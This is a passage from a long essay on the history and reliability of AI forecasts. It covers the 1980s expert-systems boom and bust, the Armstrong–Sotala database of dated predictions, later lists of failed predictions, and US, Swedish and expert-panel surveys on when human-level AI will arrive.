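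Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most worried. He described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and was delighted to think that computers could now hold everything a person knows. When Schank said that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are." Schank said that companies such as Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and the company presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department, so that research would lose its funding along with the products.

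Schank also admitted to a failed forecast. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that fifty might not be enough. His admission concerned the science of intelligence and was a much bigger retreat than anything the panel said about products.

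John McDermott disagreed with the premise. He said the customers he met were cautious, and he often described a grander role for the system than they had in mind. But when someone in the audience asked for a successful expert system from the past five years other than XCON, his firmest examples were also from Digital. The company had four or five newer systems in use, though less widely than XCON, including XCEL, which many of its sales staff were starting to use. He had only secondhand reports that users valued systems at other companies, such as the Drilling Advisor. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shake-out among the companies but thought government funding would probably increase. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

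The transcript of the meeting shows that leading researchers, at the height of the boom, thought outsiders misunderstood what expert systems could do. They disagreed about whether this misunderstanding would matter, and the panel as a whole did not foresee a crash. In popular accounts, Schank and Minsky jointly warned of collapse, but Minsky was not on the panel.

### Why the boom ended

Rules were expensive to keep up to date. If, in the parts example, the manufacturer brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller, the first rule adds an unneeded controller, which takes up a slot, and the customer ends up paying for a cabinet and a power supply as well. The fault is easy to find among three rules, but when there are thousands, each written to suit the others at the time, someone has to be employed to look for it, and the products never stop changing. Even with XCON, less of the work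 went into the AI itself than into serving the growing number of people who had to deal with the program.

The systems also failed in situations their writers had not thought of. If a customer wants the computer on a submarine, the program will still add a cabinet that does not fit through the hatch, because no rule mentions hatches. Bar-Hillel had described the same problem with the toy box and the playpen, and the builders had avoided it by choosing subjects in which few outside facts mattered. According to the National Research Council, McCarthy called such systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. At the 1984 panel, Chandrasekaran had objected to the belief that bigger versions would fix this. He said people saw a few working systems and concluded that "all it takes is more of the same". He also thought that analysing an expert's knowledge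 was a skill that was hard to teach, and that people would blame AI for the failures of those who lacked it.

The hardware business collapsed first. Researchers wrote most American AI programs in Lisp, a language McCarthy had invented for handling symbols and lists. The ordinary computers of around 1980 ran Lisp slowly, so companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed for it. General-purpose workstations improved every year because they had a far larger market to pay for their development, and once they ran Lisp well enough, few customers had a reason to buy specialized ones. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopaedia article, dates the collapse of the market to 1987. The collapse had little to do with whether expert systems worked, since customers who were satisfied with the software could still stop buying the machines.

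Figures for the whole AI industry are rough. Russell and Norvig say it grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, whereas A Medley of Potpourri's *AI winter* (2021), a blog's copy of a later encyclopaedia text, describes a "billion-dollar" industry beginning to collapse in 1987. By the late 1990s, according to a review that the National Research Council cites, the North American market for expert systems was about $250 million a year, or some 70% of all commercial AI, which implies a total AI market of roughly $360 million. The size of the fall is uncertain because the earlier total includes hardware and the two may differ in other ways. The same review estimated that more than 12,000 expert systems were still in use, and programmers were building small ones into other software. In 1984, John McDermott had correctly predicted that the list of working systems would be much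 longer in a few years.

### What became of the government projects

In October 1989 ICOT showed its computer to Americans for the first time, at Argonne National Laboratory. It was the size of two refrigerators and did not talk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), the project's leaders acknowledged that the AI advances they had expected had not come. Fuchi said that the main goal was now parallel processing, and that by this standard progress was "very satisfactory". This machine had 16 processors, and the team had left one with 64 at home because of its weight. The final machines had up to 512, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Writing at the end of the project, Furukawa still expected a machine capable of a billion inferences a second around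 2000. The project came fairly close to its engineering target but fell far short of what it had promised the public.

The New York Times reported the project's end in June 1992, in an article Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless," Fuchi told the paper, and now the critics complained that he had failed. MITI offered the software free to anyone, but much of it ran properly only on the project's own inference machines, which the participating companies had built as prototypes and never put into production. Japan had bet on special hardware for the logic language Prolog, much as the American companies had for Lisp.

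The project's planners talked of contributing to world science, but the original announcement, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted it, also promised technology for Japan's computer industry and "bargaining power" for the country. This counts against the defence in Nakamura and Shibuya's *Japan's technology policy* (1996) that the project was basic research for the world's benefit and never had commercial competitiveness as a goal. An outside evaluator argued more persuasively in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in detail, and that much of ICOT's programme had fixed phases and milestones from the start.

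In America, DARPA stopped new Strategic Computing spending on AI in 1988, four years after Ohlander had predicted that funding would probably grow. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised", though it had technical successes, and that its managers carried on under the name "high performance computing". Some of the money produced results years later. In 1984 DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition, and from 1986 it supported a small company called Dragon Systems. In July 1997 Dragon released a program that took dictation at a natural speaking pace with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Its founders had used the probability that one word follows another, rather than the hand-written rules of English that rival researchers relied on.

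## A database of 95 dated predictions, and later lists of failed ones

People still quote Simon's and Minsky's forecasts partly because they were wrong, so those forecasts cannot show what forecasters in general expected. That requires predictions collected regardless of how they turned out. The Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter search the literature from 1950 onwards, and they found 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. People who thought it impossible gave no date, so the 95 leave out the firmest sceptics.

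### Reducing each prediction to a year

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the date by which a predictor gave AI a 50% chance, and the median expert's date for a group. If someone predicted only partial or superhuman AI, rather than human-level AI, he left the date unchanged because the list had about as many of each.

He had to judge some phrases by their context. Someone who wrote in 2000 that AI would come "within thirty years" might have meant any time up to 2030, with a midpoint of 2015, or 2030 itself. The two readings are 15 years apart, which is wider than the ten-year band in the paper's main finding.

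Armstrong also attributed 62 of the predictions to experts, a category that included software developers as well as AI researchers, and 33 to journalists, writers and amateurs.

### Always twenty years away

The predictions partly support the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put its arrival 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The usual explanation is that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but comes after the forecaster's career ends. Armstrong and Sotala call the experts' cluster weak evidence for this, and about two thirds of the experts gave other dates. Predictions fifty years apart were common, and three experts chose years after 2100.

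The two men had expected experts to do badly. Research on expertise suggests that people judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, but a forecaster of human-level AI usually never finds out. Some forecasters had also reasoned that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. This follows only if nothing else needs to be discovered first, and they often gave no argument for that assumption.

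The study's most solid finding is that experts disagree, since people whose dates are fifty years apart cannot all be nearly right. The similarity between experts and non-experts is weaker evidence. If two non-experts had answered differently, the non-experts' share would have changed by six percentage points, and Armstrong and Sotala concede that experts might still be more accurate.

AI Impacts pointed out that a forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. Suppose she thinks that in any year without human-level AI, there is a 3% chance that it will arrive in the next. The chance that it still will not have arrived after 23 years is 0.97 to the power of 23, or just under 50%. If she is asked for the year by which it is more likely than not to have arrived, she will therefore say 2013 in 1990 and 2033 in 2010.

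Sarma and colleagues still mention the pattern in 2026, calling it "moving horizon" bias and warning that the data are limited. Recent surveys of researchers do not fit it well. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved thirteen years earlier, and a fixed habit of mind would not have produced that shift.

### The predictions that had already failed

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed. The range of waits they had predicted for AI was much the same as in the whole database. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts objected that predictions of a short wait come due first, so the failed ones are not a fair sample of past predictions. In the invented record below, forecasters never change their habits. In each of three years, one person says AI is 10 years away, another says 20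 and another says 30.

| Year of prediction | "In 10 years" | "In 20 years" | "In 30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed in 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 |
| 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 | open until 2030 |

In this example, six predictions have failed by the end of 2010, of which three are ten-year predictions and only one is a thirty-year prediction. The failed predictions looked ahead under 17 years on average, compared with 20 for the whole record, although the forecasters of 2000 behaved exactly like those of 1980. If the failures and the whole record look alike, as in the real database, the later forecasters must have differed from the earlier ones. The resemblance Armstrong and Sotala found therefore does not show that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes.

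AI Impacts found a better reason for suspicion when it compared predictions made before and after 2000. Both groups put human-level AI a similar number of years away, which counts somewhat against the later predictions if the earlier methods were bad. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the similarity is not very surprising.

### The Maes–Garreau law

A less flattering theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab had colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she compared the dates they and others had given for this technology with the years in which each would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for every one of them. Maes did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, tells the story in The Technium's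 *The Maes-Garreau Point*. There he proposed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime, and named this law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

Kelly collected his own set of predictions for the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI makes the future unimaginable. Only half of them, rather than most, placed it before the predictor's death, assuming that everyone lives to 100. With an ordinary lifespan, the share could only be smaller.

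Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter idea that the predicted dates cluster around the predictor's death. They could estimate how long the person would live for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the estimated date of death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test, based on age. If the law held, older people would expect AI much sooner. A 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would put it about 50 years away, and a 70-year-old would put it about 10 years away. The correlation between age and predicted distance was −0.017, practically zero.

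The law may still hold for predictions of mind-copying, which would save the forecaster's life in a way that human-level AI alone would not. AI Impacts also takes the result as some evidence against wishful thinking in general. That inference is weak, because people can wish for things other than survival, such as research funding.

### Who makes predictions in public

In 2015 AI Impacts cleaned up the database, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's prediction, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few entries, and ended with 65. It recorded up to two years for each prediction instead of Armstrong's one. These were the latest year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI was less likely than not, and the earliest by which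 it was more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method, so the change in method made little difference to the typical date.

All six predictions from before 1980 put AI closer than the median for the whole set, which was 30 years away. If early and late forecasters thought alike, each early prediction would have an even chance of falling below the median, and all six would do so only once in 64 times. This calculation assumes six independent opinions, which is generous, since Minsky thought that Simon shared his view. Still, the early forecasters probably did expect AI sooner than later ones did. They also expected it sooner than other experts at the time. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Sotala sorted the database into the same bands as Michie's 1972 poll and found that the poll's answers were clearly later.

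Predictions also differed by who made them. Among those made since 2000, researchers working specifically on AGI had a median date of 2033, and other AI researchers had a median of 2051. The six people who were neither researchers nor futurists had a median of 2101, though that is too few people to conclude much. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. She offered three explanations: they may be overoptimistic about their own projects, they may know something others don't yet know, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. She could not tell from the shapes of the prediction curves which explanation was right.

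AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that the bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups, which is roughly two decades here. But a group can be selected for optimism and still be right. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that AI company leaders are an obviously optimistic group but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress.

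Selection also affects individuals, because people who expect human-level AI early have more reason to publish their dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example that can be illustrated with hypothetical numbers. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and they expect human-level AI in 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and a researcher who collects predictions records their dates. The other five have no reason to bring it up. The median of all ten dates is 2050, but the median of the five on record is 2025. The record is therefore 25 years too early as a summary of what the ten believe, even though nobody has misreported anything.

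Something similar happened in the original database. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can converse like a human. The compilers entered Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

Surveys should have less selection bias, since most people agree to take part before they see the question. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys gave later medians, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one gave a median two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts very roughly estimated the overall gap at less than a decade. The true gap could be wider, because someone who says in public that AI will exist by 2060 may think it likely well before then.

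Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three narrow sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from Alexander Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had created the website that published most of the interviews, and one of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspected that someone who knew different people would have found quite different forecasts when searching for them.

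### The lists of 2026

Wang and Potter at least looked for predictions of every kind, while more recent compilers have started from the failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* exists in four versions, which differ mainly in how they count. One lists 23 people with one missed prediction each, and another lists 29. A third counts every statement separately and reaches 44 by 30 people, six of them by Elon Musk. The shortest lists six predictions by four people, three of them by Musk. It carries the note "5,747 pages in 8m 12s", so the pages were presumably read mostly by software.

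To qualify for the longer versions, a prediction had to come from a named, notable person, be possible to prove wrong, and have a deadline that had passed by 28 August 2026. Only 11 of the 23 predictions in the first version concern human-level or superhuman AI, and the rest cover topics such as chess, self-driving cars and jobs. Some entries are doubtful. Turing's 1950 forecast depended on computers having a certain amount of memory, and a few others were company goals. Keenable flags these problems in the longer versions, but the shortest attributes the *Life* quotation to Minsky without mentioning that he denied it.

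Even a list without doubtful entries could not show how often forecasters are wrong. Suppose one person made fifty predictions, of which five failed, and another made five, all of which failed. Each would contribute five entries, though the first was right nine times out of ten. Keenable describes its list as "a curated sample, not a census", but even a complete list of failures would have this defect, because it would omit the successes. The compiler has left out any successful predictions about chess or self-driving cars, though for human-level AI itself there are no undisputed successes to include.

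The rule about deadlines also skews the list towards overoptimistic predictions, which qualify as soon as they fail. Someone who said in 2023 that AI would solve no Millennium Prize problem before 2050 has been wrong since September 2026, but the rule would keep that prediction off the list until 2050. The fact that only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic is therefore weaker evidence of optimism than it looks. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, another such list, includes only forecasts that proved "far too optimistic". Its stated purpose is to help readers calibrate their expectations, but calibration means checking how often things happen against how confidently people predicted them, which also requires the predictions that came true.

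AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successful predictions as well as failed ones. By 4 September it had logged 11 predictions and settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He appears three times on Keenable's list of 44, always as a failure. The Ledger's 20% success rate is weak evidence, because one different verdict would change it by 20 points and the Ledger chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are hardly typical.

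One of the Ledger's four misses also depends on how it was graded. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them. The Ledger counted this as a miss because AI had not displaced radiologists by about 2021. Their number in the United States grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. That refutes his advice about training, but it does not settle whether the software could read scans better than a radiologist, which is what he predicted.

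Some people avoid picking only failures by fixing the list of predictions, or of predictors, before looking at the results. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of the 78 predictions it has published since 2018, giving half credit for partial hits and a written reason for each verdict. The report grades its own predictions, but anyone can check the grades. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, some reaching to 2050. He planned to grade them every year, and in the first grading, Brooks (2019), he left the original text unedited, including typos. Luu graded people who had not volunteered for it, taking their names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and then looking up predictions they had made long enough ago to check.

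## Surveys of Americans, 2017 to 2023

Ordinary people rarely publish predictions about AI, so evidence of their expectations comes mostly from surveys. A few surveys from 2017 to 2023 are the main basis for the claim that the public expects human-level AI much too soon.

### Zhang and Dafoe's survey

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a report from the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, describes the views of 2,000 American adults whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in June 2018. Baobao Zhang was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center. They described their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive". Most of their questions were about attitudes, such as whom people trusted to develop AI, but one asked for the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey researchers' term for human-level AI, would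 exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey said HLMI would exist when machines could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human, and it told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people. The answers are in the report's chapter *High-level machine intelligence*.

| Chance that HLMI will exist | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
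| Lower quartile, all respondents | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Median, all respondents | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Upper quartile, all respondents | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| Median, 195 people with a computing or engineering degree | 50% | 70% | 73% |

No respondent could have chosen 54%, the median for 2028. Respondents picked one of seven bands, and Zhang and Dafoe converted each band to a single figure, such as 50% for "40–60%" and 70% for "60–80%". About 13% of people answered "I don't know". According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, Zhang and Dafoe replaced these answers with the average of the others, which was 54%. The middle person in the ranking was one of the people who didn't know. Among people who chose a band, the median answer was 40–60%, which the questionnaire labelled "equally likely as unlikely". The full distribution is in the Center's *Appendix B*.

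The typical American with an opinion thought HLMI was as likely as not by 2028. Some respondents may have meant only that they had no idea. The same survey asked about the chance of 15 global risks within ten years, and the middle band was the most popular answer for eight of them. On average, respondents gave a 49% chance that someone would use weapons of mass destruction and kill large numbers of people. If a person picked the middle band for HLMI out of ignorance, the calculation counts that answer as a belief that HLMI is as likely as not by 2028, because 2028 was the first year the survey offered.

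Ignorance cannot explain all of the answers, though. Only 10% chose the middle band for 2068, and 41% thought HLMI by then was more than 95% likely. (A few people seem not to have thought hard about it. Forty-six gave HLMI less than a 5% chance by 2068, but only 29 gave it so little by 2038, although the chance of something having arrived cannot fall with time.)

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Zhang and Dafoe used that paper's method to calculate a 50% date for the public, so that they could compare the public with experts. The public's 50% date was 2026 and the researchers' was 2061, 35 years later.

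The researchers also disagreed widely with one another. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74. This 44-year gap is larger than the gap between the researchers as a whole and the public.

Zhang told an interviewer, in the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that the public's early date had surprised her. She suggested that people might have a different idea of what AI is, or might not understand what goes into developing it. Her survey with Dafoe lends some support to the first explanation. Asked which technologies use AI, 64% of respondents picked robots that can interact with people, but only 36% picked Google Search and 29% Google Translate. Still, it is not obvious why someone who pictures a robot should expect HLMI sooner.

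People with computing degrees gave almost the same answers as everyone else for 2028 and 2038, and were clearly more doubtful only about 2068. If the public differed from the researchers because it knew less about the technology, this group should have been much closer to the researchers. However, it included only 195 people, and a degree in computing or engineering need not involve any AI.

### Whether the definitions caused the gap

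The researchers surveyed in 2016 had forecast something harder, using the same strict definition as the 2023 survey of researchers. The public's definition of HLMI only required a machine to beat the median human at almost all tasks, at any cost. The median American cannot translate Portuguese, so a machine that translates it badly already meets that part of the definition. An easier target should be reached sooner, so the wording might explain some of the 35-year gap.

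Zhang and Dafoe doubted that a difference in definitions explained the gap, partly because they thought the gap was too big. But changes of wording can have very large effects. In 2016, researchers gave a date 45 years away when Grace and colleagues asked about every task, and 122 years away when they asked about every occupation. Researchers also gave a far later date for occupations in 2023. Since wording moved the experts' forecast by 77 years in 2016, it could in principle account for a gap of 35 years.

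The other reason was a pilot survey that Zhang and Dafoe had run in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They wrote that it had used the researchers' definition and had still produced early dates. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. However, the definition they printed described computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which could complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as the average person can. Unlike the researchers' definition, it did not require machines to do every task, or to do tasks better or more cheaply than people. The pilot therefore could not show how Americans would answer the researchers' question. In the interview Zhang repeated that the definition was the same, though she allowed that the difference between the two main surveys "might have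 caused some difference" in the answers.

A better test is to give researchers a definition close to the public's, as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) later did in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They surveyed 296 AI researchers, most of them in late 2019. Most were told that human-level machine intelligence meant machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result by the same method and got 2058, so the easier definition had not brought the date forward.

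The definitions don't match exactly, because "the median person paid to do them" is a higher standard than "the median human". In translation, for example, a machine has to beat the median translator, not the median American. Zhang and colleagues also gave the strict 2016 wording to 49 people who had answered it then, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076. If the strict wording added 16 years to forecasts in 2019, looser wording could explain part of why the public's date is earlier. But 49 people are too few to establish that, and 16 years is less than half of the gap.

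The form of the question, by contrast, probably narrowed the 35-year gap between the public and researchers. The public gave probabilities for fixed years. In both surveys of researchers, some did the same, while others named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Those who named years expected HLMI much sooner, and the published dates combine the two groups, so they are probably earlier than they would have been if every researcher had answered the public's form of the question. Zhang and Dafoe were probably right that the definitions do not explain most of the gap, though neither of the reasons they gave shows this.

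Only one study from these years asked experts and non-experts about human-level AI at the same time and with the same definition. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) asked when a computer might be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 548 non-experts had a median 50% date of 2039, more than two decades earlier than the medians for 200 AI researchers (2061) and 101 roboticists (2065). For a 90% chance, the non-experts said 2060 and the AI researchers 2109.

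Walsh's non-experts were not a sample of the public, and most were not American. They found the survey through a link at the end of an online article about a program that beat leading poker players and the jobs that machines might take. About 36% of the site's readers were Australian and 29% American, and 85% had a degree. People who finish such an article and then answer a survey may well expect more of AI than the general public does. Even so, they predicted human-level AI 13 years later than Zhang and Dafoe's respondents did, so how much sooner the public expects it than experts do varies a good deal with who answers and how the question is worded.

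The gap between public and expert forecasts also depends on which experts one chooses. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI the same question. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, one year later than the median for Walsh's readers. The largest group among the 170 came from a conference on AGI, whose researchers tend to give early dates. Walsh thought his own experts were more representative, and concluded that the public's expectations might need dampening so that disappointment doesn't bring on another AI winter.

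### AGI in two years, human-level AI in five

Between May and July 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed 1,099 American adults as a supplement to its regular survey on AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the results. The survey asked people to guess how many years it would be until someone created the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. The median answers were two years for AGI, or by the middle of 2025, and five years for each of the others, or by the middle of 2028.

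This order is strange, because most people who work on AI use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for roughly the same thing and "superintelligence" for something far beyond both. By those meanings, the first two answers should have matched and superintelligence should have come later, if only slightly later for anyone who believes in Good's intelligence explosion. Instead, the answers for AGI and human-level AI were three years apart, and the answers for human-level AI and superintelligence were the same.

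Pauketat and colleagues deliberately left the three terms undefined to learn how people responded to the words themselves. Many respondents had probably never come across the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and may have taken it to mean AI in general, or something like the chatbots they had just started using. The answers cannot confirm this, and they also don't show that any one person expected the three in that order, since each median comes from a separate question.

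The repeated "five years" is suspicious too. In the main AIMS survey of the same year, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), the median estimate for sentient AI was also five years. The questionnaire defined sentient AI as AI that can have experiences such as happiness and suffering. Human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI are very different things, so a person who gives the same figure for all of them may just mean "fairly soon". The two-year figure is therefore poor evidence that Americans expected human-level AI by 2025, although the five-year figure suggests that they expected it well before most researchers did.

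The medians also leave out everyone who answered that the event would never happen, which can lower them substantially. Suppose eleven people answer the question. Two say that AGI already exists, which counts as zero years. Seven say 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 years, and two say "never". Without the last two, the median, or middle answer, is two years. If they are counted as expecting a longer wait than anyone else, it is five years.

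The effect of leaving out people who say "never" depends on how many there are and how spread out the answers near the middle are. For sentient AI, 20% said that it already existed and 10% that it never would. Leaving out that 10% puts the reported median 45% of the way along the full ranking of answers instead of halfway. The share of sceptics also depends on the question. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 24% said no and 38% were not sure. The question about timing had no "not sure" option, so many people without a view presumably made up a number.

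Surveys of researchers also fail to represent some sceptics. When Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to researchers' answers, they assumed that HLMI was certain to arrive eventually, but noted that some respondents may not believe this.

The 50% date for HLMI was 2026 in the 2018 survey, and the median guess for human-level AI was 2028 in the 2023 one. This difference doesn't show that Americans had become slightly more cautious, because the surveys used different definitions and question forms and treated people who didn't know differently. In their review of opinion research, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results are "heavily dependent on question framing, sampling methods, and timing".

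### How far wrong the public could be

In 2018, the public expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 35 years earlier than researchers had forecast in 2016. How far off the public was depends on when HLMI arrives.

| HLMI arrives in | Public's date of 2026 | Researchers' date of 2061 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years early | 33 years late |
| 2032 | 6 years early | 29 years late |
| 2043 | 17 years early | 18 years late |
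| 2044 | 18 years early | 17 years late |
| 2061 | 35 years early | exactly right |
| 2080 | 54 years early | 19 years early |

The halfway point between the public's date and the researchers' is the middle of 2043. If HLMI arrives before then, the public will have been closer than the researchers, and much closer if it arrives in 2032. The public's date was still too soon, because with less than a month of 2026 left, machines cannot do almost all economically relevant tasks, which include cleaning hotel rooms and rewiring houses. But nobody can yet say that it was a worse forecast than the researchers'.

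The researchers' estimate has since moved closer to the public's, and by 2023 it was 2047. That reduces the gap between their estimate and the one Americans gave in 2018 from 35 years to 21, and puts the halfway point between the two in the middle of 2036. This does not mean that the public had good reasons for its estimate in 2018. People who expect most things to happen soon will sometimes be closer than experts without knowing anything the experts don't.

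Comparing years also treats a date with a 50% chance as a firm prediction. The researchers surveyed in 2016 put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at only 10%, and 2025 passed without it. The public put the chance at about 50% by June 2028 and 70% by 2038. Its error would be modest if HLMI had not arrived by the first date, and more serious if it had not arrived by the second.

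## Surveys of the public since 2024

In the American surveys up to 2023, the public expected human-level AI much sooner than most researchers did. Newer surveys mostly suggest the opposite. In 2024, most Swedes thought machines would never do every job as well as people, and on an American panel that started in 2025, the public has usually forecast slower progress than the experts. But hardly any of the new surveys repeated an old question, so the different results may be due to the questions rather than a change in opinion.

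### Swedish expectations in 2024

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey from the summer and autumn of 2024. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults, first online and then on paper, and 1,026 answered, about one in four. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six possible developments. If they said it would, they chose a period, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

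Most people (82.6%) expected major medical advances, and 40.9% expected a very large rise in unemployment. Fewer expected superintelligent machines "that become impossible for humans to control" (33.9%). The least expected of the six developments was computers or robots "that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans" (28.4%).

| | Within 5 years | 6–10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
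|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do all jobs as well as people | 4.8% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 3.1% | 6.4% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

The two rows look inconsistent. A superintelligent machine should be able to do a job as well as an ordinary person, so more people should expect machines that do all jobs than expect uncontrollable superintelligence. At least one Swede in twenty must have expected uncontrollable superintelligence but not machines that do all jobs. The true share is probably higher, because some others will have expected machines that do every job and stay under control.

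These people were not necessarily confused. "All types of jobs" includes hairdressers, midwives and priests, and anyone who can think of one exception should answer no. A machine could also outwit every general without being able to do manual work. The 2023 researchers' survey excluded work where being human is itself the advantage, but the Swedish question did not. The superintelligence question did not define "superintelligence", and its scenario was familiar from films, so some people may have said yes to express a worry. The 28% therefore probably understates belief in human-level AI, and the 34% combines a forecast about machines' abilities with a forecast about losing control of them.

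The yes-or-no format matters as much as the wording. If a thousand people all thought there was a 45% chance that machines will one day do every job, all of them should answer "will not", and the survey would report that 0% expect it. If they were asked for a probability instead, as Americans were in 2018, their median answer would be 45%. The Swedish questionnaire also had no "don't know" option, so respondents without a view had to take a side, whereas Americans could choose "equally likely as unlikely".

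Fors Connolly and colleagues say their wording may have made people more sceptical because it resembles the question about automating every occupation. Researchers gave a far later date for that than for automating every task.

The abstract's claim that Swedes projected AGI "beyond 20 years" is misleading. Among those who expected machines to do all jobs, only about a fifth chose more than 20 years, and the median answer was 11 to 15 years, near the low end of that range. If the survey had excluded everyone who answered "never", as the American survey of 2023 did, its headline date would have been about 2035, well before the date researchers forecast. With those people included, the median Swedish answer is "never".

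People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later (the correlation between self-rated knowledge and predicted date was 0.14). Their predicted dates for machines doing all jobs were no different from other people's.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask experts and the public the same questions every month. At the start, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

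Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research and been especially engaged in it. The institute reweights their answers to match the national population. For instance, if 60% of a sample but only 40% of the country had degrees, each graduate's answer would get a weight of two thirds and each non-graduate's a weight of one and a half. If participants like long surveys about the future more than most people do, reweighting cannot correct for that, because no census records it.

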